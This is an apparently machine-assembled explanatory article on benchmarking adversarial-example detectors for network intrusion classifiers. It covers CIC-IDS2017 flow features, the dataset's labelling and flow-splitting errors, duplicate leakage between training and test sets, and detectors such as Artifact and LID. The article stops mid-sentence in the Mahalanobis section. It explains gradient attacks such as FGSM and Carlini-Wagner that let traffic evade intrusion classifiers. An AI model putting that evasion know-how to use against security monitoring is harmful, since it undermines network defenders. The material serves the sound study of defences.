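# Benchmarking adversarial-example detectors on network intrusion data and other tabular data

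## Network flows, intrusion classifiers and adversarial examples

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Older systems match traffic against signatures of known attacks. This gives few false alarms, but *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) points out that it fails on attacks nobody has catalogued. Many newer systems instead use a machine-learning model trained on examples of traffic. As in image recognition, someone who knows how such a model works can often change an input slightly and flip the model's answer. An adversarial detector is a separate test that tries to catch these altered inputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues built one for network traffic in *MANDA*, and they observe that most defences against altered inputs were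 designed for images. Network traffic reaches a model in a very different form from images.

### From packets to a row of numbers

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. Storing every packet takes a lot of resources on fast links, which can carry up to 100 gigabits per second. *Flow Monitoring Explained* describes a less demanding method, which is to group the packets into flows and keep a summary of each. *RFC 7011* (Claise, 2013), the Internet standard for exporting these summaries, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and have certain properties in common. Traditionally these properties are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol, together called the "5-tuple". (A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular application on a machine.) The summary, called a flow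 record, holds measurements of the whole set, such as its total bytes.

Many of the records in intrusion research come from CICFlowMeter, a Java program. The 5-tuple identifies one direction of a conversation, but CICFlowMeter combines both directions in one flow. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the first packet determines which direction counts as forward, and the program computes many statistics separately for each direction. A TCP flow normally ends with a packet that closes the connection. UDP has no such packet, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout, for which the institute gives 600 seconds as an example. The output is a table with one row per flow and more than 80 features: durations, packet counts, packet sizes, gaps between packets, rates, and counts of the control flags that packets carry. CICFlowMeter also produced the table in the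 institute's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, which covers five days of staged traffic from July 2017 and labels every flow as benign or an attack.

Before training a model, researchers usually drop the columns that merely identify the machines, such as addresses. What remains is the feature row. An invented one, cut down to six features, might look like this:

| Destination port | Duration (microseconds) | Forward packets | Backward packets | Total bytes | Bytes per second |
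|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 2,000,000 | 10 | 8 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The last column is redundant, since 6,000 bytes in two seconds is 3,000 bytes per second. Real rows have the same redundancy. FKIE-CAD's *cic ids2017*, a catalogue entry on the dataset, reproduces a row from a password-guessing attack on a website. The flow lasted 5,185,118 microseconds, with 1,022 bytes sent forward and 2,321 backward. Its listed rate of 644.73 bytes per second is the sum of the two byte counts divided by the duration.

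### The classifier and the attacks on it

The intrusion classifier takes a feature row $x$ and returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. There may be two classes, benign and malicious, or one for each type of attack. The model can be small. Wang and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, with 78 features per flow from CIC-IDS2017 as input. The system is usually passive. It copies traffic from the network, turns it into rows, and sends an alert when the classifier labels a row malicious.

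Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model answer wrongly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that random noise causes far fewer errors than these perturbations, even when the noise is much larger.

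Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of $n$ features by at most $\epsilon$. Moving every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon \bar{w} n$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average absolute weight, so many small changes can add up to a large one. For equal $\epsilon$ and equal weights, an attacker can shift the total for a row of 78 features about a tenth as far as for a 784-pixel image. Traffic models are still vulnerable, as the figures below show.

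The same idea gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest of the standard test attacks:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is about the true label $y$. Its gradient shows, for each feature, whether an increase or a decrease would make the model more wrong. The attack takes a single step, changing every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make, measured here by the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. The formula assumes that the attack has the same strength on every feature, an assumption that *Feature Squeezing* (2017) makes explicit and that is natural for pixels.

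The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps, clipping the result after each one to keep it within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library of attacks, treats BIM as PGD without a random starting point, and Wang and colleagues call the two essentially the same. Counting them as two distinct attacks therefore overstates the variety of a benchmark.

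The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few features. It ranks features by how strongly increasing each one would push the model towards a chosen wrong class and away from the others, then increases the top-ranked feature. It repeats this until the predicted label changes or it reaches the limit on how many features it may change.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give the wrong label. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the label is wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the attack, stresses the contrast with FGSM, which was designed for speed rather than minimal changes.

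On NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, Wang and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of 90.64% on unaltered flows. With no cap on the change to each feature, FGSM reduced this to 2.42%, BIM to 0.08% and CW to zero. The straight-line distance between original and altered rows was 2.57 for FGSM, 1.53 for BIM and 0.96 for CW. CW therefore reduced accuracy the most while changing the rows the least, which is one reason why a detector's success against FGSM is weak evidence that it will detect CW.

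Researchers differ on what counts as an adversarial example. Kurakin and colleagues use the term for everything an attack produces, including images that the model still labels correctly. Wang and colleagues alter only flows that the classifier originally labeled correctly, and test their detector on the successful alterations. The stricter usage suits the study of detectors better, because if failed attempts stay in the test set, the detection rate partly measures how well the detector catches inputs that did not fool the classifier. Under this usage, an adversarial flow is one altered so that the intrusion classifier mislabels it, and a clean flow is one that nobody has altered in this way.

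### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks need the classifier's gradient, and therefore access to its internals. Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Grey-box and black-box attackers can still send the classifier inputs and see its outputs.

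Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, draw the lines differently, by the output that an attack requires. They call attacks that need the model's confidence scores grey-box and attacks that need only the final label black-box. The difference matters because an attacker with scores can estimate the gradient without seeing inside the model, by nudging a feature up and down and comparing the two results. An attacker who gets only labels has a harder job. Attackers who lack access to the model can also work on a substitute, since an example made to fool one model often fools another.

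An attacker's knowledge of an adversarial-example detector is separate from their knowledge of the classifier. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but only black-box access to the detector, so "white-box" in a paper on detectors may refer to the classifier alone. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector as well, is a much more demanding test.

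### Why a row is not a picture

Every feature in an image is a brightness on the same scale, which allows a principled definition of a "small" change. Goodfellow and colleagues note that common image formats discard differences below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to them. A feature row mixes microseconds, bytes, counts and port numbers. Suppose an engineer rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, and the longest flow in the table lasts 600 seconds. An FGSM budget of 0.01 then allows a change of six seconds in duration, which could lengthen the invented flow above from two seconds to eight. The same budget allows its destination port to move by 655, from 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, to 1098. Port numbers are really categories, and Rosenberg and colleagues argue that "small" has no meaning for a change from one category to another. The flow's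 rate should also change to 750 bytes per second, which is its 6,000 bytes divided by eight seconds, but FGSM changes the rate according to the rate's own gradient and ignores this calculation.

Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, report that generic attacks suit traffic poorly, partly because of this interdependence of flow features. Wang and colleagues distinguish the feature space, which contains every possible row of numbers, from the problem space, which contains every sequence of packets that someone could send. The two coincide for images, since any grid of valid pixel values is a picture, but an altered row of flow features may not match any real traffic, so this must be checked separately. Anyone can confirm that an altered photograph of a washing machine still shows a washing machine, but nobody can tell at a glance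 from 78 altered numbers whether the attack they describe would still work.

### Two tasks called detection

Security researchers use "detection" for finding intrusions, and researchers on adversarial examples use it for finding altered inputs. The two tasks have different right answers on the same flow. An attacker may disguise a malicious flow as benign, or alter a benign flow so that it sets off an alarm, which makes four populations in all:

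| Flow | Right answer of the intrusion classifier | Right answer of the adversarial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean benign | Benign | Clean |
| Clean malicious | Malicious | Clean |
| Adversarial, made from malicious | Malicious | Adversarial |
| Adversarial, made from benign | Benign | Adversarial |

The second row causes confusion. An undisguised denial-of-service attack counts as a clean flow, so an adversarial detector that flags it has made a mistake, even if the network's owner might welcome the alarm. The third row assumes, as Wang and colleagues state explicitly, that the altered flow is still malicious. If the alteration has made the attack harmless, "benign" is the correct label and the classifier has not been fooled.

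Two rates describe an adversarial detector's performance. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial flows that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean flows that it wrongly flags. With invented numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial flows | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean flows | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The TPR here is 900/1,000, or 90%, and the FPR is 50/1,000, or 5%. The FPR combines errors on benign traffic and on ordinary attacks, because both count as clean flows. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 clean flows are benign and 200 are malicious, and all 50 false positives are among the malicious ones. The detector has then wrongly flagged a quarter of the ordinary attacks as adversarial, even though the FPR is still 5%. A detector that mostly reacts to unusual traffic could easily behave like this.

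Most detectors produce a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. For the separate components of their detector, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean data, which fixes each component's FPR at about 5% as long as new clean traffic resembles the old. A lower threshold catches more adversarial flows but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial flow scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. TPR, FPR and AUC don't depend on how rare adversarial flows are in real traffic, but the proportion of alarms that are false depends on it heavily.

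## Audits of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset

Research on detecting adversarial examples in network traffic often uses test flows from CIC-IDS2017, so errors in the dataset can distort a detector's measured true-positive and false-positive rates. Since 2021, several groups have re-examined the dataset's raw packets and found mistakes in its flows, features and labels. Some of these mistakes barely affect an intrusion classifier's overall score but matter a good deal in a test of an adversarial-example detector.

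### Five days of staged traffic

Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani built the dataset at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which had reviewed eleven earlier datasets and considered most of them out of date and unreliable. Their testbed had a victim network of 12 machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Mac OS behind a firewall, and an attack network of four machines. The ordinary traffic came from software that imitated 25 people browsing the web, transferring files, logging in to remote machines and sending email. A mirror port, which copies everything passing through a network switch, sent the traffic to a storage server.

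Recording ran from 9 a.m. on Monday 3 July 2017 to 5 p.m. on Friday 7 July. Monday has only benign traffic. On the other days the team launched attacks in scheduled windows, most of them lasting between a few minutes and an hour. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, give the number of flows that carry each label:

| Day | Attacks, with number of flows |
|---|---|
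| Tuesday | Password guessing on FTP (7,938) and SSH (5,897) |
| Wednesday | Denial of service with the tools Hulk (231,073), GoldenEye (10,293), Slowloris (5,796) and Slowhttptest (5,499); Heartbleed (11) |
| Thursday | Password guessing on a website (1,507), cross-site scripting (652), SQL injection (21); infiltration (36) |
| Friday | Port scan (158,930), distributed denial of service (128,027), botnet (1,966) |

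Denial of service (DoS) overwhelms a server with requests, and the distributed version (DDoS) does so from several machines. Heartbleed exploits a bug in encryption software to read a server's memory. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection insert code into a web page or a database query. Infiltration starts with a victim opening a malicious file, and a port scan tries many ports on a machine to see which respond. Of the dataset's 2,830,743 flows, 2,273,097 (80%) are benign. Hulk, a DoS attack, accounts for 41% of the attack flows.

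CIC-IDS2017 was convenient for research on adversarial examples because the institute published finished tables alongside the raw packets, so researchers could run FGSM or CW on the tables without processing any traffic. According to Rosay and colleagues, the vast majority of publications use these tables. Roshan, Zafar and Haque (2023), in *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection*, chose the dataset because it was up to date and had 14 classes of attack, and tested FGSM, JSMA, PGD and CW on a subset of it. Few people checked the contents. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, complain that researchers took a classifier's high score as sufficient proof that the data were sound.

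### One connection, three rows

Engelen and colleagues read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the packets into rows, and found an error in how it detects the end of a TCP connection. It ended the flow at the first packet with the FIN flag, which means only that the sender has no more data to send. The other side acknowledges that packet, and the connection stays open until that side has sent a FIN too.

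Rosay and colleagues trace what happens next. In this invented example, a client fetches a page from a web server:

| Packet | Sender | Content | Row in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | SYN (request to connect) | 1 |
| 2 | Server | SYN and ACK (agreement) | 1 |
| 3 | Client | ACK (acknowledgement) | 1 |
| 4 | Client | Request for a page | 1 |
| 5 | Server | The page | 1 |
| 6 | Server | FIN | 1 |
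| 7 | Client | ACK | 2 |
| 8 | Client | FIN | 2 |
| 9 | Server | ACK | 3 |

Packet 6 closes the first flow. Packet 7 then belongs to no open flow, so the program starts a second one, which packet 8 closes. Packet 9 starts a third, which stays open until the 120-second timeout because no packet arrives to close it. If the same machines reuse the same ports before then, the program treats packet 9 as the first packet of an unrelated connection.

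Engelen and colleagues call these leftovers "TCP appendices" and found that they make up 25.9% of the dataset. They also found that CICFlowMeter ignored the RST flag, which aborts a connection, so two separate connections could end up in one row. After they fixed both faults, the dataset shrank from 2.83 million rows to 2.27 million. The number of FTP password-guessing flows fell by half, from 7,934 to 3,984, because almost every real flow had an appendix. The number of port-scan flows hardly changed, since most of them end with a reset.

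An appendix contains no data, so it should look much the same after a page view as after an attack. Rosay and colleagues expected this to confuse classifiers, especially since some appendices of attack flows are labelled as attacks and others as benign. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) could still distinguish the appendices of different attacks. It relied on details such as header length and initial TCP window size, which reflect the software that sent the packets, so it had learned to recognise traits of the attack tools that are unrelated to the attacks themselves.

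### Attacks in name only, and attacks marked benign

The original labels were assigned by address and time, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack window received the attack's label. Engelen and colleagues examined the contents and found many such flows in which the attacker sent no data. For example, the botnet's controller rejected two out of three connections from infected machines. In the slow denial-of-service attacks, the server had often already gone down and could not answer.

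They gave these flows a new label, "Attempted". This reduced website password guessing from 1,365 flows to 151, cross-site scripting from 679 to 27, botnet traffic from 2,208 to 738, and Slowhttptest from 5,109 to 1,742. Their published table lists 447,362 "Attempted" flows in total, but this appears to be an error. That is exactly the number of benign rows that disappeared in the earlier TCP repair, whereas the attack classes lost only 9,103 flows to the new label.

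Whether an attempted attack is malicious depends partly on the definition. A network's owner would want to know that an infected machine is trying to contact its controller. Engelen and colleagues argue, however, that a classifier that judges each flow separately cannot link a failed connection to a larger campaign, and they counted attempted attacks as benign in their own experiments.

Some attack traffic is also labeled benign. According to the institute's schedule, the attackers took over a Windows Vista machine on Thursday afternoon and used it to scan the other clients. Rosay and colleagues found many flows from that afternoon that looked like a port scan but were labeled benign. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, also report mislabeled attacks and published a corrected version of the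 dataset. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, count 64,185 Thursday port scans in that version, about 18% of the day's flows. The original labels and Engelen and colleagues' correction include no port scans for that day.

Lanvin and colleagues also found that some packets in the capture are out of order and others appear twice. Pekar and Jozsa found that between 3.6% and 6.1% of packets are duplicates, depending on the day. Duplicates inflate a flow's packet and byte counts and shorten the average gap between packets.

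Hulk is supposed to make a server hold connections open, but Engelen and colleagues found that the version in the testbed sent requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Relabelling the traffic or recalculating its features cannot fix this, because the packets themselves are wrong. Hulk, the largest attack class in the dataset, is therefore a poor example of the real attack.

### How much the errors change the scores

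Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the original table and on their corrected one. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, averaged 0.99 both times when weighted by class size. The score for some individual classes rose sharply, from 0.60 to 0.99 for botnet traffic, from 0.77 to 0.95 for website password guessing and from 0.18 to 0.79 for cross-site scripting, though the test set for cross-site scripting was tiny. In the original table, the forest identified botnet traffic by RST packets, which means it had learned to recognise failed connections.

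Rosay and colleagues compared seven algorithms on the original data and on their own rebuilt version. The random forest's accuracy rose only from 99.90% to 99.96%, but the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with flat boundaries, rose from 88% to about 97%. Pekar and Jozsa ran random forests on five versions of the dataset and got high scores on all of them.

These results are compatible with the "significant differences" in Lanvin and colleagues' title, because a flexible classifier trained and tested on the same flawed table can learn the flaws, and because benign traffic and denial of service dominate the average. Pekar and Jozsa warn that high performance can hide problems in the data. Such problems are harder for an adversarial-example detector to handle, because it has to distinguish deliberate anomalies from accidental ones.

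### Corrections that disagree

Rosay and colleagues found 34 miscalculated features in the original table but could not obtain the version of CICFlowMeter that had produced it. They traced several errors to the code of a later version, which counts the first packet twice when computing packet lengths and swaps the counts for some flags. Rather than repair CICFlowMeter, they wrote a new program, LycoSTand, and used it to build LYCOS-IDS2017. LycoSTand closes a TCP flow at the first FIN or RST and discards the packets that follow until a new connection starts. Because they could not tell which Thursday-afternoon flows were attacks, they left out the whole afternoon, which contained every infiltration flow.

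Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the institute's follow-up dataset, and released improved versions of both datasets. Zaro's preprint (2026), *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses the improved CIC-IDS2017, removes repeated rows, and counts "Attempted" flows as benign, as the people who released the dataset recommended. In the table below, the second column of counts covers Engelen and colleagues' final version without its "Attempted" flows, and the last covers the data left after Zaro's cleaning.

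| Family | Original | TCP repair and "Attempted" label | LYCOS-IDS2017 | Improved release, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,273,097 | 1,823,964 | 1,395,659 | 1,432,904 |
| DoS (four tools) | 252,661 | 171,779 | 176,293 | 171,634 |
| DDoS | 128,027 | 95,123 | 95,683 | 95,144 |
| Port scan | 158,930 | 159,023 | 160,106 | 7,695 |
| FTP and SSH password guessing | 13,835 | 6,953 | 6,962 | 6,933 |
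| Botnet | 1,966 | 738 | 735 | 736 |
| Web attacks | 2,180 | 190 | 2,033 | 104 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0 | 36 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The corrected versions have mostly similar flow counts for the large classes. Their counts for web attacks differ more than tenfold because LYCOS-IDS2017 keeps flows in which the attacker sent nothing. Researchers who report using "the corrected CIC-IDS2017" therefore need to name the release and explain how they handled the attempted attacks. Pekar and Jozsa, for instance, dropped those flows from Engelen and colleagues' version.

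Researchers also disagree about when a flow should end. Engelen and colleagues follow the TCP specification and wait for both FINs. Pekar and Jozsa object that commercial flow-monitoring tools usually stop at the first FIN or RST, so a classifier trained on complete connections would receive different rows in practice. They also found a new fault in the repaired CICFlowMeter. It keeps updating a flow that has ended until a new connection begins or the timeout expires, so some rows have more than 100 FIN or RST flags. In Engelen and colleagues' version of the dataset, 40,779 of Wednesday's flows have more than two RSTs and 38,267 of these are attacks, so classifiers can use the RST count as another shortcut.

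Not all adversarial studies have switched to the corrected versions. Roshan and colleagues (2023) describe their data as a subset of the institute's CICIDS-2017. The only cleaning they report is removing empty and infinite values before splitting the rows into training, validation and test sets. Their results and Zaro's are both labelled CIC-IDS2017 but come from quite different data tables.

### Repeated rows

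After removing rows with missing or infinite values, Zaro had 2,099,971 flows. Zaro then discarded 384,774 of these (18%), leaving 1,715,197. Of the discarded flows, 384,746 were exact duplicates, with the same features and label as another flow. The other 28 had features that also occurred under a different label. Half of these were benign and half were port scans.

Almost all the duplicates must be benign flows or port scans, because the DoS, DDoS, password-guessing and botnet counts in the table above barely change between the second column and the last, while port scans fall by about 95%. A scan sends much the same small probe to one port after another, and Zaro had already dropped the columns for ports, addresses and times, so thousands of probes became identical. The duplication is harder to spot in the institute's own machine-learning table, where two probes may differ only in the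 destination port.

The number of web attack flows fell for a different reason. Engelen and colleagues had already reduced it from 2,180 to 190 by repairing flows and changing labels, and Zaro's count of 104 comes from a later release. Heartbleed had only 11 flows from the beginning.

### Near-copies in training and test data

Most experiments split the rows at random, often with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Suppose a row occurs $k$ times and each copy goes to the training set with probability 0.7. The probability that a copy in the test set has a twin in the training set is then

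$$1 - 0.3^{\,k-1}$$

This probability is 70% for a row that occurs twice and 97% for one that occurs four times. The port scans average about 20 copies per distinct row, and the probability for a row with 20 copies is almost 100%.

Rows that appear in both the training and test sets make an adversarial detector look better than it is. A clean test flow with a duplicate in the training data is at distance zero from that data, while an altered flow is usually further away, which favours any detector that measures closeness to the training data. Duplicates also help detectors trained on adversarial examples. FGSM has no random element, so applying it to two identical rows with the same label, one in each set, produces two identical adversarial rows, and the detector is tested on an example it was trained on. Repeated rows within the test set also make that set look larger than it is. A thousand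 altered port scans made from 50 distinct rows provide about as much evidence as 50.

Removing exact duplicates solves only part of the problem. Zaro points out that flows from the same attack session have almost identical statistics, and a random split still puts them in both the training and test sets. To estimate the effect, Zaro also split the data by time, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the latest 30%. The table shows the share of known attacks that three intrusion classifiers caught, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. XGBoost is another method based on decision trees, and the 1D-CNN is a small neural network.

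| Classifier | Attacks caught, random split | Attacks caught, split by time | FPR, random split | FPR, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 96.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The tree-based classifiers' detection rates fall very little, so the random split did not inflate them much once exact duplicates were removed. The neural network misses many more attacks, and false positives rise by 40% to 60% for all three classifiers. The rise in false positives is probably the more important result for adversarial detectors, because their thresholds are also set on clean traffic. Zaro tested only intrusion classifiers this way, and the performance of a detector that depends on distances to training flows could fall further.

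Splitting by time within each family still puts the early part of a session in the training set and the late part in the test set. A split by whole days would prevent this, but nearly every attack type appears on only one day, so testing on Friday's data would mainly measure how well the classifier handles attack types it had never seen.

### Wrong labels and columns that give attacks away

Wrong benign or malicious labels affect the benchmark through the intrusion classifier, though they do not directly change the adversarial detector's correct answer. For example, the original table labels some flows as web attacks even though the attacker sent no data. If FGSM changes such a row until the classifier labels it benign, the benchmark records a successful evasion, and a detector that lets the row through gets a miss. Under Engelen and colleagues' relabelling, however, "benign" would be the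 correct label.

Port scans mislabelled as benign can raise a detector's false-positive rate on clean flows. Some detectors, including MANDA, look for disagreement between the classifier's prediction and the class structure of the data, and a mislabelled scan can produce this disagreement without any attack on the classifier. Flagging the scan is a real false positive, but the bad label caused it. The 64,185 scans equal about 2.3% of all flows in the original table, so a detector that flagged them all would use up nearly half of a 5% false-positive allowance.

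Faulty features can have the opposite effect and make detection too easy. Rosay and colleagues list eight features in the original table that are zero in every row because of calculation errors. FGSM may change any feature, including these, and a rule that checks the eight columns for non-zero values would then catch the altered flow. Four more features duplicate other columns. The average packet size, for instance, appears under two names, and if an attack changes the two copies differently, comparing them would reveal it. A detector that relies on such signs can score very well even if it can't recognise an adversarial flow in correctly calculated data. Dropping the constant and duplicate columns before running any attack prevents this.

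### Classes too small to measure

If a detector caught adversarial versions of all 11 Heartbleed flows, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate would still be about 72% to 100%. A 30% test split contains only about three of these flows, and catching all three gives an interval of 29% to 100%. Both intervals are too narrow because they assume the flows are independent, but all 11 come from a single 20-minute window. Zaro excluded Heartbleed and infiltration for lack of data and had 32 web-attack flows in each test set.

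A detection rate pooled across attack types can hide failures on the rare ones. After Zaro's cleaning, DoS and DDoS make up 94.5% of the attack flows, so the pooled rate mostly measures detection of denial of service. If a benchmark successfully altered every attack flow, a detector could miss all 104 web attacks, catch everything else and still have a true-positive rate of 99.96%.

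## Image-domain detectors applied to flow records

Adversarial-example detectors compute their scores from the input, the classifier's output, or its activations, which are the values produced by neurons in the hidden layers. Output and activation scores work on any neural network, whether its inputs are pixels or packet counts. Input-based scores often depend on properties of images that a row of features lacks. Even when a formula can be applied to tabular data unchanged, its settings may need to change and its assumptions may not hold.

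### Density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, introduced the detector that later studies call Artifact. They assume that real inputs lie on a "manifold", a thin region within the space of all possible inputs, and that attacks push inputs off it. Their first score estimates how densely training data surround the input:

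$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector of the last hidden layer, $t$ is the predicted class, and $X_t$ is the set of training inputs from that class. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly a training input's contribution falls with distance. A flow that the classifier labels benign but that lies far from the benign training flows gets a low density.

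An adversarial input close to the wrong class's manifold can still have a high density, so the second score measures the classifier's uncertainty. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network $T = 50$ times, and calculate the variance of the outputs $\hat{y}_i$:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\right)$$

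If four passes gave a flow benign probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the variance would be 0.125. Four identical probabilities would give a variance of zero. A logistic regression makes the final decision by weighting the two scores and turning them into a probability. On standard image datasets, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, with randomly disturbed images counted as clean.

Both scores can run on a neural network that takes flow records as input. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies the uncertainty score to classifiers of brain recordings. But this score requires a classifier with dropout, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes as a drastic limitation. A random forest has no dropout or hidden layers, so neither score works on it.

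The density formula also sums contributions without dividing by the size of the class. This makes no difference on CIFAR-10, where each class has 6,000 images. In Zaro's cleaned version of CIC-IDS2017, however, the benign class has almost 14,000 times as many flows as the web attack class, so a clean web attack could easily get a lower density than an adversarial flow that is classified as benign. Dividing by the class size, as Feinman and colleagues do in their general definition of density, would remove this bias.

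Implementers can also disagree about where to measure density. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the density score as using the logits, the network's raw class scores, although Feinman and colleagues use the last hidden layer. For a two-class version of the small network in MANDA, using the logits would mean measuring density on two numbers per flow instead of 50.

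In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found that the best bandwidth ranged from 0.26 on CIFAR-10 to 3.79 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the formula above, a neighbour at distance 1 contributes 0.93 with the larger bandwidth and about 0.0000004 with the smaller one, so a traffic study can't simply copy a bandwidth from an image study.

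They also found a weakness in the uncertainty score. A detector that used only this score and was trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 0.03 against a version of BIM that kept perturbing images after their labels had changed. The extra steps moved the images so far past the decision boundary that dropout hardly affected the network's predictions, which seemed more certain than those for clean images. A large perturbation budget could have the same effect on flows.

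### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues' own score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by four, and doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight, so the growth rate indicates the number of dimensions. Clean inputs are supposed to vary in relatively few directions. An attack can usually change every coordinate, so an adversarial input should have neighbours in more directions and a higher LID. For the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

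$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each by the largest, 4, and taking logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which average −0.592. The LID estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the distances were 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, the estimate would be about 26. A high LID means that the nearest neighbours are all at similar distances.

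Ma and colleagues calculate an LID at every layer of the network, comparing each input with a random batch of 100 clean ones and using 20 or 30 neighbours. A logistic regression then combines the LIDs from all the layers. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.82 for FGSM and 0.99 for an optimisation-based attack similar to Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0.70 and 0.94 for Artifact's two scores combined.

LID can be calculated for any neural network that takes flows as input, but the assumption behind it may not hold as well for flows as for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a flow row has about 78, so an attack on flows has far fewer spare dimensions to move into. JSMA uses fewer still because it changes only a few features. The detector also has less information to work with, since a small traffic classifier may have only two or three layers, whereas Ma and colleagues obtained 26 LID values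 per image from their CIFAR-10 network.

Exact duplicates break the LID estimate. If the nearest neighbour is a copy of the flow, the distances might be 0, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average is too, and the LID is zero however far away the other neighbours are. If all $k$ neighbours are copies, the formula contains 0/0 and is undefined. Ma and colleagues' definition excludes these cases by assuming that distances are positive and have a smooth distribution.

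Replacing zero with a small constant avoids the infinity, but the result then depends on the constant. In this example, 0.001 gives an LID of 0.43 and $10^{-10}$ gives 0.16. Computing LID on hidden-layer activations doesn't help, because identical rows produce identical activations. Near-copies cause a similar problem, since a neighbour actually at distance 0.001 also gives 0.43.

Like other distance-based detectors, an LID detector looks better than it is when clean flows have copies, because the copies give those flows very low scores. How often this happens depends on which rows the detector searches for neighbours. For a row with 20 copies among 2.1 million flows, a random batch of 100 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a copy, whereas a search of the whole table always finds one.

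### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of a class, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. A gap of 2 counts as 2 where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 0.2 where it is 10. Detectors based on it usually work on hidden-layer activations and score an input by its distance from the nearest class:

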